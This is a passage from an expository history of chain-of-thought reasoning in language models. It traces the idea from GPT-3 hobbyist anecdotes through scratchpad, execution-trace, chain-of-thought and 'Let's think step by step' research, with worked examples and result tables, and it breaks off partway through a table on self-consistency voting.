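The commenter also recommended having several characters discuss a problem, with a critic who interrupts after each line. A text by one author tends to stay consistent with what it has already said, so an early error leads to further errors. A second character gives the text a natural place to correct them. A few months later, Hendrycks and colleagues attributed their models' failures to a similar "snowballing effect".

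These tips did not work for everything. The commenter tried to make GPT-3 rhyme by giving it several attempts, splitting words into syllables, reminding it of the word to rhyme with and having it write out the pronunciation first, but none of these helped. Supplying the rhymes worked for a handful of lines before the model went off track. Few hobbyists listed their failures so carefully, and this list is an early sign that extra text helps with some kinds of task and not others.

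The commenter's explanation was that GPT-3 adds one token after another and can't go back to revise, while people write several drafts. Gwern's advice to GPT-3 users instead pointed to the limited computation in a single forward pass, and he therefore suggested turning a problem into a multi-step process, such as a dialogue.

If the model fails because it can't revise, it should benefit mainly from second drafts, but if Gwern is right that one pass is too short for the calculation, working that the model writes once and never corrects should help too. The later results on grade-school problems favour Gwern's explanation, since those models gained a great deal from a single written solution, although they also had a calculator.

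In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models: Beyond the Few-Shot Paradigm* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell turned advice of this kind into a research paper. They treated a prompt as a way to direct the model's work as well as show it examples. For a simple arithmetic problem, they wrote in the prompt that the solution would proceed by splitting the problem into steps. Kojima and colleagues, who tested "Let's think step by step" in 2022, acknowledged this as a similar phrase and noted that Reynolds and McDonell had treated it as an example for one task and had not measured its effect across reasoning problems.

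### How much the anecdotes prove

On 17 July 2020, the day of kleptid's tweets, Gwern reminded GPT-3 users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A bad answer may only mean that the prompt was bad. This was a good argument against dismissing GPT-3 after one failure, and it also applies to the reader who could not reproduce Robertson's results.

A correct answer can also mislead, especially when it is a short number. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-3 gets a certain sum right 20% of the time without any steps. A player who makes up to five attempts then has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of seeing the right answer. If the player posts only the successful attempt, and it happens to include some working, the working will look like the cause. Any screenshot posted without a count of the attempts has this problem. Robertson dealt with it better than most. He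 stated that he did not re-roll unless he said so, and he re-rolled only when the model gave no answer, which is less serious than re-rolling wrong answers.

Showing that steps help requires comparing the same model's scores on the same problems with and without them, so a count of attempts would still not have been enough. Neither Robertson nor oceaninthemiddleofanisland reported success rates for the two conditions. A commenter on Robertson's post added that the examples most likely to spread are those where it is hardest to see how much work the human has done through the prompt. He thought only a little of this was happening in Robertson's case.

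Selection could also make GPT-3 look worse than it was. Critics who tested GPT-3 that August first tried their problems on AI Dungeon, dropped the ones it answered reasonably and kept no record of them. The remaining 157 problems produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. The critics rightly called these numbers essentially meaningless.

At least one hobbyist, Brockman, reported a score, in a 2020 entry in Gwern's directory titled *Word in Context: Agent and Agent Clarification (69% Dev)*. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets about 50%. Brown and colleagues had reported 49.4% for GPT-3 with ordinary few-shot prompts. The 69% that the two-agent dialogue reached on the development set is strikingly higher, but the two scores come from different prompts and different sets of questions, so the gap can't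 be attributed to the dialogue alone. The test also concerns the meaning of words, so the result doesn't show whether explanations improved GPT-3's arithmetic.

### Did gamers get there first?

Alex Reisner revived the story in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, in an article that Gwern's directory lists as *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. Lara Translate summarizes the claim more modestly, saying that the players were among the first people to see what researchers now call chain of thought. An April 2026 copy of the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* already includes the 4chan posts but has neither Reisner's article nor Robertson's post, so Gwern found the players without the article.

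The 4chan posts appear to be the earliest recorded cases of people getting GPT-3 to work through a sum by asking for an explanation. Anyone else with access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could have seen the same thing and told nobody. Robertson's post was public for almost six years before it entered the directory, and there may well be others like it.

Ling and colleagues had trained a network to write rationales before its answers in 2017, three years before the game had GPT-3, so it goes too far to say that the players invented the technique. Academic surveys also count 2020 work by Shwartz and colleagues among the early attempts to improve answers with intermediate text. The players' new observation was that GPT-3 could write useful steps after ordinary pretraining when simply asked, whereas the 2017 network had needed a large set of human rationales to learn from.

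A player who had seen Holo solve an equation knew that the trick could work, but couldn't tell how often it would or whether a larger model would gain more from it. Researchers measured the effect, first in fine-tuned models, with mixed results. Systematic comparisons on arithmetic using prompts alone came with Wei and colleagues in 2022.

It is harder to say who deserves credit for explaining why writing out the steps helps. The 4chan user's remark about talking to the model like a person is about getting a sensible answer, not about the amount of computation. Gwern identified the limit of a single forward pass, and in 2021 Nye and colleagues published a fuller version of that argument, with experiments. Reisner, as Lara Translate summarises him, holds that steps work because they add context that steers the model towards a precise answer. That is true, but it leaves out the extra computation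 the model does while writing that context.

None of these sources shows that Wei and colleagues got the idea from the players. Robertson opened his post by calling the idea "un-original" and claimed only that his implementation was the first he knew of.

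## Scratchpads for addition and program execution, 2021

In November 2021, Nye and colleagues at Google trained language models on computer-generated steps for long addition, evaluating polynomials and executing short Python programs, and compared the results with direct answering. Seven of the twelve researchers had also worked on an August paper that left them with an unanswered question about programs.

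### Writing programs without being able to run them

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, August 2021) tested models with up to 137 billion weights on Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short tasks for beginners, such as removing the spaces from a string. Each task comes with a description, a correct Python function and three test cases that pair an input with the right output. With a few examples in the prompt, the largest model wrote working programs for 59.6% of the tasks. When the same model was given a correct function and an input, it predicted what the function would return correctly 16.4% of the time.

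These two numbers exaggerate the gap, because a writing task counted as solved if any of 80 attempts passed the tests, while the model had only one attempt at predicting an output. A second comparison is stronger evidence that the model struggled to follow code. When the prompt contained the function and two of its test cases, the model predicted the third output correctly 28.8% of the time. When the description replaced the function, the model scored 28.6%. Only the function fully determines the output, so a model that could follow code should do much better with it. Austin and colleagues concluded that the models were in some sense not really reading the source code and executing it.

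Fine-tuning on 5,236 examples of execution raised the score to 20.8% when the model was given only the code. It also made the largest model slightly better at writing programs, and the researchers suspected that more detailed execution data might improve it further. The paper has one small sign that naming an intermediate step can help. A fine-tuned model solved a word problem about diluting acid in fewer than 10% of attempts, but in 40% when the question included a hint to calculate the volume of acid first.

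Zaremba and Sutskever had already trained a recurrent network to predict a program's output from its text in *Learning to Execute* (2014). The network, which had about 2.5 million weights, read a short Python program one character at a time and then wrote the number it prints. One of the programs sets j to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. The network could keep the intermediate totals only in its fixed-size internal state, so the researchers used only programs that need a single pass from left to right and a constant amount of memory, which ruled out nested loops.

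Zaremba and Sutskever reported 99% accuracy in adding two nine-digit numbers. They scored each digit separately and gave the network the correct earlier digits each time it predicted the next one, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. If errors at that rate were independent, about 90% of ten-digit answers would be entirely correct. Programs were harder. For 5997 − 738, the network trained with their best method wrote 5229 instead of 5259, a wrong answer with three of its four digits right. They warned that a network could score well by memorising fragments, or by adding each column and ignoring the carries, and suggested testing for this with problems very different from the training data.

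### The sum of 29 and 57

Nye and colleagues changed what the model writes. For the question "2 9 + 5 7", a training example in their format continues like this (a pair of tags, left out here, separates the scratchpad from the final answer):

```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
8 6
```

The first line copies the question and sets the carry, C, to 0. For the second line, the model adds 9 and 7, leaves out those two digits, writes 6 after the comma and records a carry of 1. For the third, it adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, with nothing to carry. The fourth line puts the last carry in front of the result, and the last line gives the answer.

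A model that answers directly has to start with the leftmost digit, which may depend on every column to its right. For example, 49,999,999 plus 50,000,000 is 99,999,999, but adding one to the second number changes the sum to 100,000,000. With the scratchpad, the model works from right to left, and each new digit depends on only two digits and a carry, which have 200 possible combinations. If lengths from one to eight digits are equally common, a training set of 100,000 sums contains each combination roughly 2,000 times on average.

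The group fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems using numbers of one to eight digits. It then tested the models on 10,000 new problems of the same lengths, as well as 1,000 problems with nine-digit numbers and 1,000 with ten-digit numbers. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could solve problems of the lengths used in training, while models that answered directly could not, even with 1 billion parameters. On the longer problems, models that answered directly failed completely, while accuracy with a scratchpad rose steadily with model size.

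The longer sums are the kind of test that Zaremba and Sutskever had asked for, though they have only one or two more digits than those in the training data. Much longer sums would have exceeded the group's limit of 512 tokens per scratchpad. Each line repeats all the remaining digits, so the scratchpad grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. If each digit and sign is one token, a ten-digit sum takes about 240 tokens and a twenty-digit sum takes more than 700.

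As in the work on grade-school problems earlier that year, the gain could have come from writing the steps or from training on examples that contained them. To separate the two, Nye and colleagues took models trained to use the scratchpad and trained them again to answer directly. If the gain came from the extra information in the examples, these models should have kept some of it, but they did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad.

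This suggests that the models needed to write the steps when answering. The examples may still have taught them something that the second round of training overwrote. The group concluded only that the extra training information did "not seem solely responsible" for the improvement. In the abstract of a 2022 workshop version, Nye and colleagues proposed that training on the steps does help, by teaching the model how to get from small calculations to larger ones. They added that the model predicts the final result better because each prediction is easier, although it has to predict many more tokens. The two views are compatible if the training mainly teaches small steps, such as adding one column, that are of little use to a model that can't write them down.

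### How small the steps have to be

Scratchpads helped less with evaluating polynomials. One such problem was to calculate −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The scratchpad had a line for each term (−7, 7 and 5), followed by the total, 5. A model with 137 billion weights, given four worked examples in its prompt, got 8.8% of 2,000 test problems right when it answered directly and 20.1% with the scratchpad. A model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 problems, got 31.8% right directly and 50.7% with the scratchpad. With 2,000 test problems, chance accounts for only a percentage point or two of such gaps.

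The fine-tuned model still got half the problems wrong, which may be partly because the scratchpad's steps were too large. To evaluate 4x³ at x = 6, a model has to compute 216 and multiply it by 4, but the scratchpad has no line for the 216. The model must also add as many as four terms in one final step. The group did not test smaller steps, so this is a guess, but in other work from the period, the size of the steps mattered a great deal.

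Recchia's *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) presented a similar idea two months before the scratchpad paper. The task was finding the remainder in long division, one of the hardest in the dataset of Saxton and colleagues, whose transformer got just under 40% right after two million training examples. Recchia used 200 demonstrations to fine-tune a version of GPT-Neo, an openly available model, that had only 125 million weights.

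Each demonstration is a list of actions on a grid that works like squared paper. A "write" action puts a symbol in a square, and a "look" action names a square and the symbol in it. The demonstrator can also clear part of the grid for rough work and insert short notes that don't affect the grid. To divide 1862 by 16, the demonstrator writes out the problem and compares 16 with 18, one digit at a time. The first digits are equal, so the demonstrator looks at 6 and 8 and notes which is larger. To find how often 16 goes into 102, the demonstrator adds 16 repeatedly on the rough side of the grid until the total reaches 112, which is too large. The demonstration ends with a note that the final remainder is 6.

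Recchia trained separate models on four versions of the demonstrations and tested each of them on 500 new problems.

| What the demonstrations contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 1.8% |
| Writing | 1.0% |
| Writing and looking | 60.2% |
| Writing, looking and notes | 81.8% |

Intermediate results alone did not help. In long division, the next digit often depends on comparing two numbers elsewhere in the text, and 200 examples are too few for a model to learn which ones to compare. The "look" actions bring the relevant digits together just before the model needs them, and the notes record the result of the comparison in the text. Recchia contrasted these very small steps with the competition solutions in the study by Hendrycks and colleagues, which covered a whole problem in a few sentences and lowered accuracy when the model wrote them out.

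A separate script kept track of the grid for Recchia's model and corrected the symbol in a square if the model misreported it. Recchia says this was rarely necessary, but the model still had a reliable external memory when it scored 81.8%. Copying mistakes caused most of the best model's 91 wrong answers. In 44 of them, the work was correct until the model miscopied the remainder into the final note, and in another 25 the first mistake was also a miscopied number.

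In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) tested how the parts of an addition scratchpad affect accuracy. They gave Codex, a version of GPT-3 for programming, three worked sums in the prompt, without fine-tuning. When numbers were written in their usual form, the scratchpad did no better than plain questions and answers. With a comma between every two digits, plain examples failed and the scratchpad helped a lot, but the model still did worse than with plain examples in the usual form. Removing either the written digits and carries or the labels that marked the carry lowered accuracy.

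Akyürek and Akyürek tested only 100 sums of each length and advised readers to treat some of the results with caution. Their finding about commas suggests that direct answering might have done better in the 2021 experiments, which separated digits with spaces, if the format had been more familiar. But the 2021 models were trained on 100,000 examples with these spaces, so the format is unlikely to explain why direct answering failed altogether.

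### Tracing a program line by line

Researchers have to design a scratchpad by hand for each new kind of problem, which Nye and colleagues called "sub-optimal". They looked for a format that would work for any procedure and chose the execution of Python programs. A program can describe addition, polynomial evaluation or any other computation, so a model that could follow arbitrary programs would not need a new format for each task.

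Their scratchpad for programs is a trace that alternates between the line of code that runs and the values of all variables afterwards. One worked example in their prompt is a function that doubles a number, v0, twice. It first adds 0 to v0, which changes nothing, and sets a counter, v4, to 2. While the counter is above 0, the function lowers it by 1 and doubles v0. Then it returns v0. With 6 as the input, the core of the trace is as follows.

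| Line that runs | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|
| v0 += 0 | v0 = 6 |
| v4 = 2 | v0 = 6, v4 = 2 |
| while v4 > 0 | v0 = 6, v4 = 2 |
| v4 -= 1 | v0 = 6, v4 = 1 |
| v0 *= 2 | v0 = 12, v4 = 1 |
| while v4 > 0 | v0 = 12, v4 = 1 |
| v4 -= 1 | v0 = 12, v4 = 0 |
| v0 *= 2 | v0 = 24, v4 = 0 |
| while v4 > 0 | v0 = 24, v4 = 0 |
| return v0 | output = 24 |

The model has to predict both columns. At each "while" line, it must predict whether the loop continues, and the value of v4 it needs is in the line just above. Each calculation changes a single variable. Nothing runs the code while the model writes the trace, so the trace is the model's prediction of what Python would do. The group then compared the predicted output with the real output.

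They began with randomly generated programs like this one, made of small numbers, loops and conditions. With three worked traces in the prompt, the 137-billion-weight model executed 26.5% of 200 test programs correctly, compared with 11% when it answered directly. The higher figure depends on a change in the scoring. The model kept ending its traces with the value of v0 instead of assigning it to "output" as the examples did, so it scored roughly zero under the original rule. In one case it correctly worked out that a function returns 20 but wrote "v0": 20 instead of "output": 20. The group decided to accept such endings. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the model can follow a program, but they chose it after seeing the results, and the original score shows how poorly the model learned the format from three examples.

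The results after fine-tuning do not have this problem. Models trained on 400 programs got 40 of the 200 programs right (20%) with direct answers and 83 (41.5%) with traces.

### Programs written by people

The main test used the MBPP tasks, which involve text, lists, library functions and recursion as well as numbers. A task counted as solved only if the model predicted the correct output for all three test inputs.

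At first, the scratchpad model solved fewer tasks than the model that answered directly. After fine-tuning on the 374 training tasks, it solved 5.1% of the test tasks (about 11), compared with 10.3% (about 22) for the direct model. The scratchpad model was slightly ahead on individual inputs, with 24.6% correct against 22.0%, but its correct answers were spread across more tasks, so it seldom got all three inputs of one task right.

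The group then used the model to generate more training data. For each of the 374 training tasks, they sampled 80 programs from the untuned model, discarded those that crashed and ran the rest on the original inputs. This gave them about 17,000 new programs with exact traces. Many of the programs did not solve their intended task, but they were just as useful for learning to trace code, because the Python interpreter records what a program does whether or not it is correct.

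They also tried two outside data sources. One contained about nine million single lines of Python, each with the values of the variables before and after it ran. For instance, b = 15 before the line b = b // 2, and b = 7 after it. The other was CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions, from which they extracted 670,904 traces. If a program crashed, its trace ended with the error message.

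| Training data | Direct, all three inputs | Scratchpad, all three inputs | Direct, single inputs | Scratchpad, single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| With model-written programs | 5.1% | 17.3% | 12.3% | 35.5% |
| With single lines and CodeNet as well | No figure | 26.6% | No figure | 46.0% |

Adding the extra programs more than tripled the scratchpad's score but halved the score for direct answering. The direct-answering score may have fallen because small changes to a program can completely change its output, and a model that sees only the output can't easily learn why. The last row has no control because the group did not train a direct-answering model on the larger collection. The safest comparison for the 26.6% is therefore 10.3%, the best direct-answering result in any version.

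The traces improved even more than the outputs. The model trained on 374 tasks predicted 24.6% of the outputs correctly but only 6.7% of the traces, so most of its correct outputs followed a trace that contained a mistake. The model trained on all the data got 46.0% of the outputs and 41.9% of the traces right.

All of these scores cover only 212 of the 500 test tasks. The models could write at most 512 tokens, and the group excluded the other 288 tasks for both methods because the correct trace of at least one input was longer than that. The best model therefore solved fewer than 60 tasks. A trace repeats every variable after every line, so a loop that runs a few hundred times will exceed the limit even in a three-line program. Nye and colleagues considered longer outputs an important but separate problem and left it to others.

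In this experiment, the extra training also made the model worse at writing code. Before it, the model could write a working program for 62% of the MBPP tasks, given 80 attempts at each. After training on all the traces, it could do so for 54%. The group fairly presented this as evidence that the training "does not completely" disrupt the model's other abilities, but the result was contrary to Austin and colleagues' earlier suspicion that detailed execution data would make models better at writing code.

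### Models trained on traces in 2025 and 2026

When longer outputs became available, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the 2021 scratchpad with room for 8,192 tokens in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on the execution of about 300,000 Python functions. On CruxEval, a test of predicting what short functions return, the model scored 49.3% after training on direct answers and 78.7% after training on execution traces. The model had about one-seventeenth as many weights as the 2021 model, but the absolute scores can't be compared because the functions and the test were different.

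For long calculations, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues replaced the growing trace with what they call a dynamic scratchpad. The model receives the program and the current values of the variables, writes the next values and discards the old ones, so its input stays short however long the program runs. The current state must then contain everything the next step needs, including information the history used to supply. In a loop over the letters a, b and a, for example, the value "a" does not show whether the loop is on its first or last letter, so the researchers added a counter.

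This method scored 73.3% on the short functions of CruxEval, worse than the ordinary scratchpad. It did better on very long calculations such as the Collatz sequence, where each step halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds one. The model could follow Collatz executions of up to 14,000 steps. A version that learned to jump several steps ahead needed about 1,500 predictions for a run of that length.

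Meta then used traces on a much larger scale. *CWM* (2025), a report by its FAIR CodeGen team, describes the Code World Model, which has 32 billion weights. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the team trained it on data that included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. To measure the traces' effect, the team trained smaller models with and without them. The traces raised accuracy in predicting outputs on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real bugs in software projects, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. It rose to 22.1% only after the team added recordings of an AI agent editing and testing code.

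This result partly answers the question Austin and colleagues raised. Models trained on traces at this scale learn to predict what code does, but their ability to fix bugs neither declines, as program writing did in 2021, nor improves. Tracing a function by hand therefore seems to be a small part of what a programmer needs. The comparison covers models with 8 billion weights before reinforcement learning, and larger or further-trained models might make better use of the traces.

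Other recent work changes what the traces record. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, described below, turns them into ordinary language. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict a program's state after a debugging command, such as stepping into a function or running to a breakpoint. For *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a language model marks 15 to 25 places in each program for the trace to record, whereas the 2021 method recorded every line. The CodeAlchemy researchers removed about 75% of the files because their traces were empty or inconsistent.

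### Rewarding right answers and short scratchpads

The models of 2021 wrote their scratchpads in formats that people had designed. At the end of their paper, Nye and colleagues called removing this supervision "a clear next step". They suggested using reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers, with the reward inversely proportional to the number of tokens in the scratchpad. The model would then have to discover for itself what to write. They hoped it would learn a general skill, so that it could reuse a method it had worked out for long addition when evaluating polynomials. They described the proposal only briefly and reported no experiment on it.

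Rewarding correct answers became central to reasoning models three years later, but the penalty for length would have caused trouble if someone had applied it literally. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time after 10 tokens of working and 40% of the time after 200. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 divided by the number of tokens, the average reward is 0.02 for the short version and 0.002 for the long one. Training would push the model towards the short version, although it is right half as often. Under this rule, a scratchpad that is twice as long has to double the accuracy to be worth writing, and few of the scratchpads in the paper would have come close.

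*CWM*, the paper on the Code World Model, describes a milder penalty for long answers. Answers quickly grew longer once reinforcement learning began, which wasted computation. At first, a correct answer received the full reward of 1 if it stayed under 8,000 tokens. Above that, the reward fell linearly to −1 at 64,000 tokens, so a correct answer of 36,000 tokens received nothing. The team gradually raised the lower limit until the penalty disappeared after 10,000 training steps, and the model could then write as much as it needed, up to the maximum length.

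*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) combines the 2021 traces with the 2021 proposal. The researchers recorded the line-by-line execution of Python programs and had a language model explain the records in ordinary language, which is closer to the reasoning that models already produce. They fine-tuned another model on these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to predict what programs return, with a reward that can be checked by running the code.

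## Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022

In January 2022, a group at Google reported that large language models write out their working on many kinds of problem, without extra training, if the prompt contains a few worked solutions. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the term "chain of thought" for these steps written in ordinary language. They systematically compared chains of thought with direct answering on maths problems, commonsense questions and small puzzles with letters and coins, whereas the 2020 evidence from GPT-3 had been anecdotal.

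### One prompt with and without steps

The group's first illustration, shortened in the table, uses the tennis-ball problem as its worked example and then asks a new question about apples.

| | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | The same |
| Example answer | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5 balls. 2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
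| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. How many does it have? | The same |
| Model's reply | The answer is 27. | 23 − 20 = 3 apples were left. With 6 more, 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

In both cases the model continues the pattern in the prompt. With the second prompt, following the pattern means writing down the 3 before adding 6 to it.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them for four of their five collections of maths problems. For the fifth, the multiple-choice AQuA, they took four solutions from its training data. Cobbe and colleagues, by contrast, had fine-tuned their models on 7,500 solutions.

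On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM model solved 17.9% when it answered directly and 56.9% when it wrote out intermediate steps. Google did not describe PaLM until April 2022, so these figures come from a later revision of the January paper. The 175-billion-weight GPT-3 model rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Codex, OpenAI's model for programming, rose from 19.7% to 63.1%, higher than PaLM's better-known result.

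Cobbe and colleagues had never tested written steps without their calculator, so it was unclear how much of their gain came from the steps. The new results show that a calculator adds little when large models write out their steps. PaLM scored 56.9% doing its own arithmetic and 58.6% with a calculator. The calculator added 2.7 points for GPT-3 and 2.3 for Codex.

In a May 2022 blog post, *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, Wei and Zhou compared PaLM's score with the 55% that OpenAI had reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 and adding a verifier. PaLM, prompted with eight examples, did slightly better than the GPT-3 system, which had trained on thousands. But PaLM has three times as many weights as GPT-3, so this does not show that prompting beats training on the same model. With a calculator, the prompted GPT-3 model scored 49.6%, below the system with a verifier but well above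 fine-tuning alone.

Outside maths the gains varied more. One task is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In one example, João Moutinho catches a pass in an American football championship, and the example solution includes the step that he plays soccer. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on this task from 80.5% to 95.4%, compared with 84% for a sports enthusiast without help. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, PaLM gained less than two points and GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5%.

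In one letter puzzle, the model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". Although the examples in the prompt all used two-word names, PaLM solved 63% of four-word names when it wrote out the steps, but failed when it answered directly. Nye and colleagues had similarly found that scratchpads worked on sums longer than those in training.

### What the method took from earlier work

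Wei and colleagues presented their method as a combination of few-shot prompting, from Brown and colleagues, and the idea that a written solution can lead a model to its answer. They credited Ling and colleagues with pioneering the use of written solutions for maths problems, and Cobbe and colleagues with applying it to a pretrained model. Few-shot prompting avoided the need to collect large numbers of good rationales, which is expensive, and the written solutions helped with multi-step problems, on which prompts with bare answers did badly.

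Maarten Bosma was an author of both the scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers, and Wei and colleagues thanked four other scratchpad authors for discussions. They described the scratchpad paper as perhaps the closest earlier work on program execution, and their own contribution as replacing its specialised steps with ordinary language, which suits any task that people can solve in words. In numerical reasoning, they described Recchia's work on long division as perhaps the most closely related.

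As Huang and Chang note in their survey, Nye and colleagues had already tried scratchpads in few-shot prompts, and four worked examples had more than doubled a large model's score on polynomials. Wei and Zhou left this out when they wrote that earlier researchers had obtained intermediate steps through fine-tuning, whereas chain-of-thought prompting needed only a prompt. The new elements in 2022 were the use of ordinary language and the range of tasks.

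### Models too small to benefit

The same eight examples had very different effects on models of different sizes. These are some of the scores on GSM8K.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 family | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
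| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |

All seven models with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse with steps. The losses on GSM8K were small because these models could solve hardly any of the problems either way. The drop is clearer on AQuA, where the smallest LaMDA fell from 23.5% to 8.3%, far below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that many replies never reached a usable answer, and Wei and colleagues observed that small models often repeated themselves or failed to finish.

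"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports that writing out steps begins to help at about 100 billion parameters. Its own table doesn't support so high a threshold. With steps, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score on GSM8K and went from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems. It also gained far more than the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. Whether steps help therefore depends on the problems and on how a model was trained, as well as on its size.

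The benefit of written steps also depends on whether the model learns from a prompt or from training. Cobbe and colleagues' fine-tuned model, with 6 billion weights, had improved greatly with written solutions and a calculator, while the prompted model, with 6.7 billion weights, lost accuracy on the same problems. Small models can benefit from written steps, but eight examples in a prompt are not enough to teach them how.

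Wei and colleagues read 45 mistakes by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to find out what larger models do better. The model misunderstood something in 20 of them, left out a step in 18, and made other errors in 7. One problem was to work out how many 6-inch pieces a person can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest converted 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8. The smaller model's arithmetic was correct, so a calculator would not have helped.

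### Three simpler explanations

A written solution gives the model an equation, more computation and a reminder of relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested whether any one of these was enough by changing what the examples in the prompt contained. The table shows results for the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K and on a puzzle in which a coin starts heads up and two people each either flip it or leave it alone.

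| What the model writes | GSM8K | Coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 49.0% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | No figure |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 50.2% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 99.6% |

Prompting the model to write only an equation before its answer worked less well on GSM8K than having it write out the steps, which suggests that the steps do more than set out the sum. On MAWPS, an easier collection, the equation gave nearly half the gain. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K problems are worded in a way that is too difficult to turn directly into an equation. In their example, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and answered 6. The expression happens to equal 9, the correct total, so the model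 also got the arithmetic wrong.

The dots, one for each character of the equation, give the model extra forward passes but no intermediate results to use. They made no difference, so not just any extra tokens help. The test leaves open whether more computation helps in general, because LaMDA had not been trained to use dots, and a row as long as an equation is shorter than a full solution. The recurrent network of Saxton and colleagues had improved with blank steps, but it had learned to use them in training.

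When the steps come after the answer, the prompt contains the same solutions in a different order. If the steps helped by reminding the model of things it knew, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting should have remained. It disappeared, so the model has to write the steps before the answer and base the answer on them.

### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the model the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced as the answer.

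Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with solutions | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a prompt worked much better than giving eight examples without worked solutions. Since the sentence doesn't show the model how to solve anything, the model must already have been able to write useful steps. Kojima and colleagues also found large gains in the largest original GPT-3 model, which suggests that much of this ability came from ordinary pretraining and not from OpenAI's later training to follow instructions.

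"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" compares 16 phrases on MultiArith. Starting the reply with "First," gave 77.3% accuracy, and a phrase about splitting the problem into steps, which Reynolds and McDonell had used in 2021, gave 72.2%. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%. The model scored 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", about the same as with no phrase. The exact wording affected accuracy, but all the effective phrases got the model to start working through the problem.

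Some of the other gains have more to do with the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. Guessing would get about half right, so many of the direct replies probably had no usable answer. When the researchers ended the prompt with the plainer "The answer is", direct answering scored 54.3% and reasoning 52.3%. The same change barely reduced the gain on MultiArith.

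Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered the score on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that it would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and answered "house". The test's correct answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly. Kojima and colleagues also noticed that on arithmetic the model sometimes reached the right answer, then kept going and changed it to a wrong one, much like the "overthinking" later seen in reasoning models.

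### A vote among several solutions

These methods generated a single solution to each problem, usually by choosing the most probable token each time. In March 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues had the model write several solutions to each problem, choosing tokens with some randomness, and took the most common final answer (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*).

In one of their problems, the model has to find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The table shows an imaginary vote among five solutions. The first three are based on ones the group printed, and the last two are hypothetical.

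| Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|
| 60 − 20 | 40 |
| 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |
| 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 | 25 |
| 60 − 15 | 45 |
| 20 + 15 = 35, then 60 − 35 | 25 |

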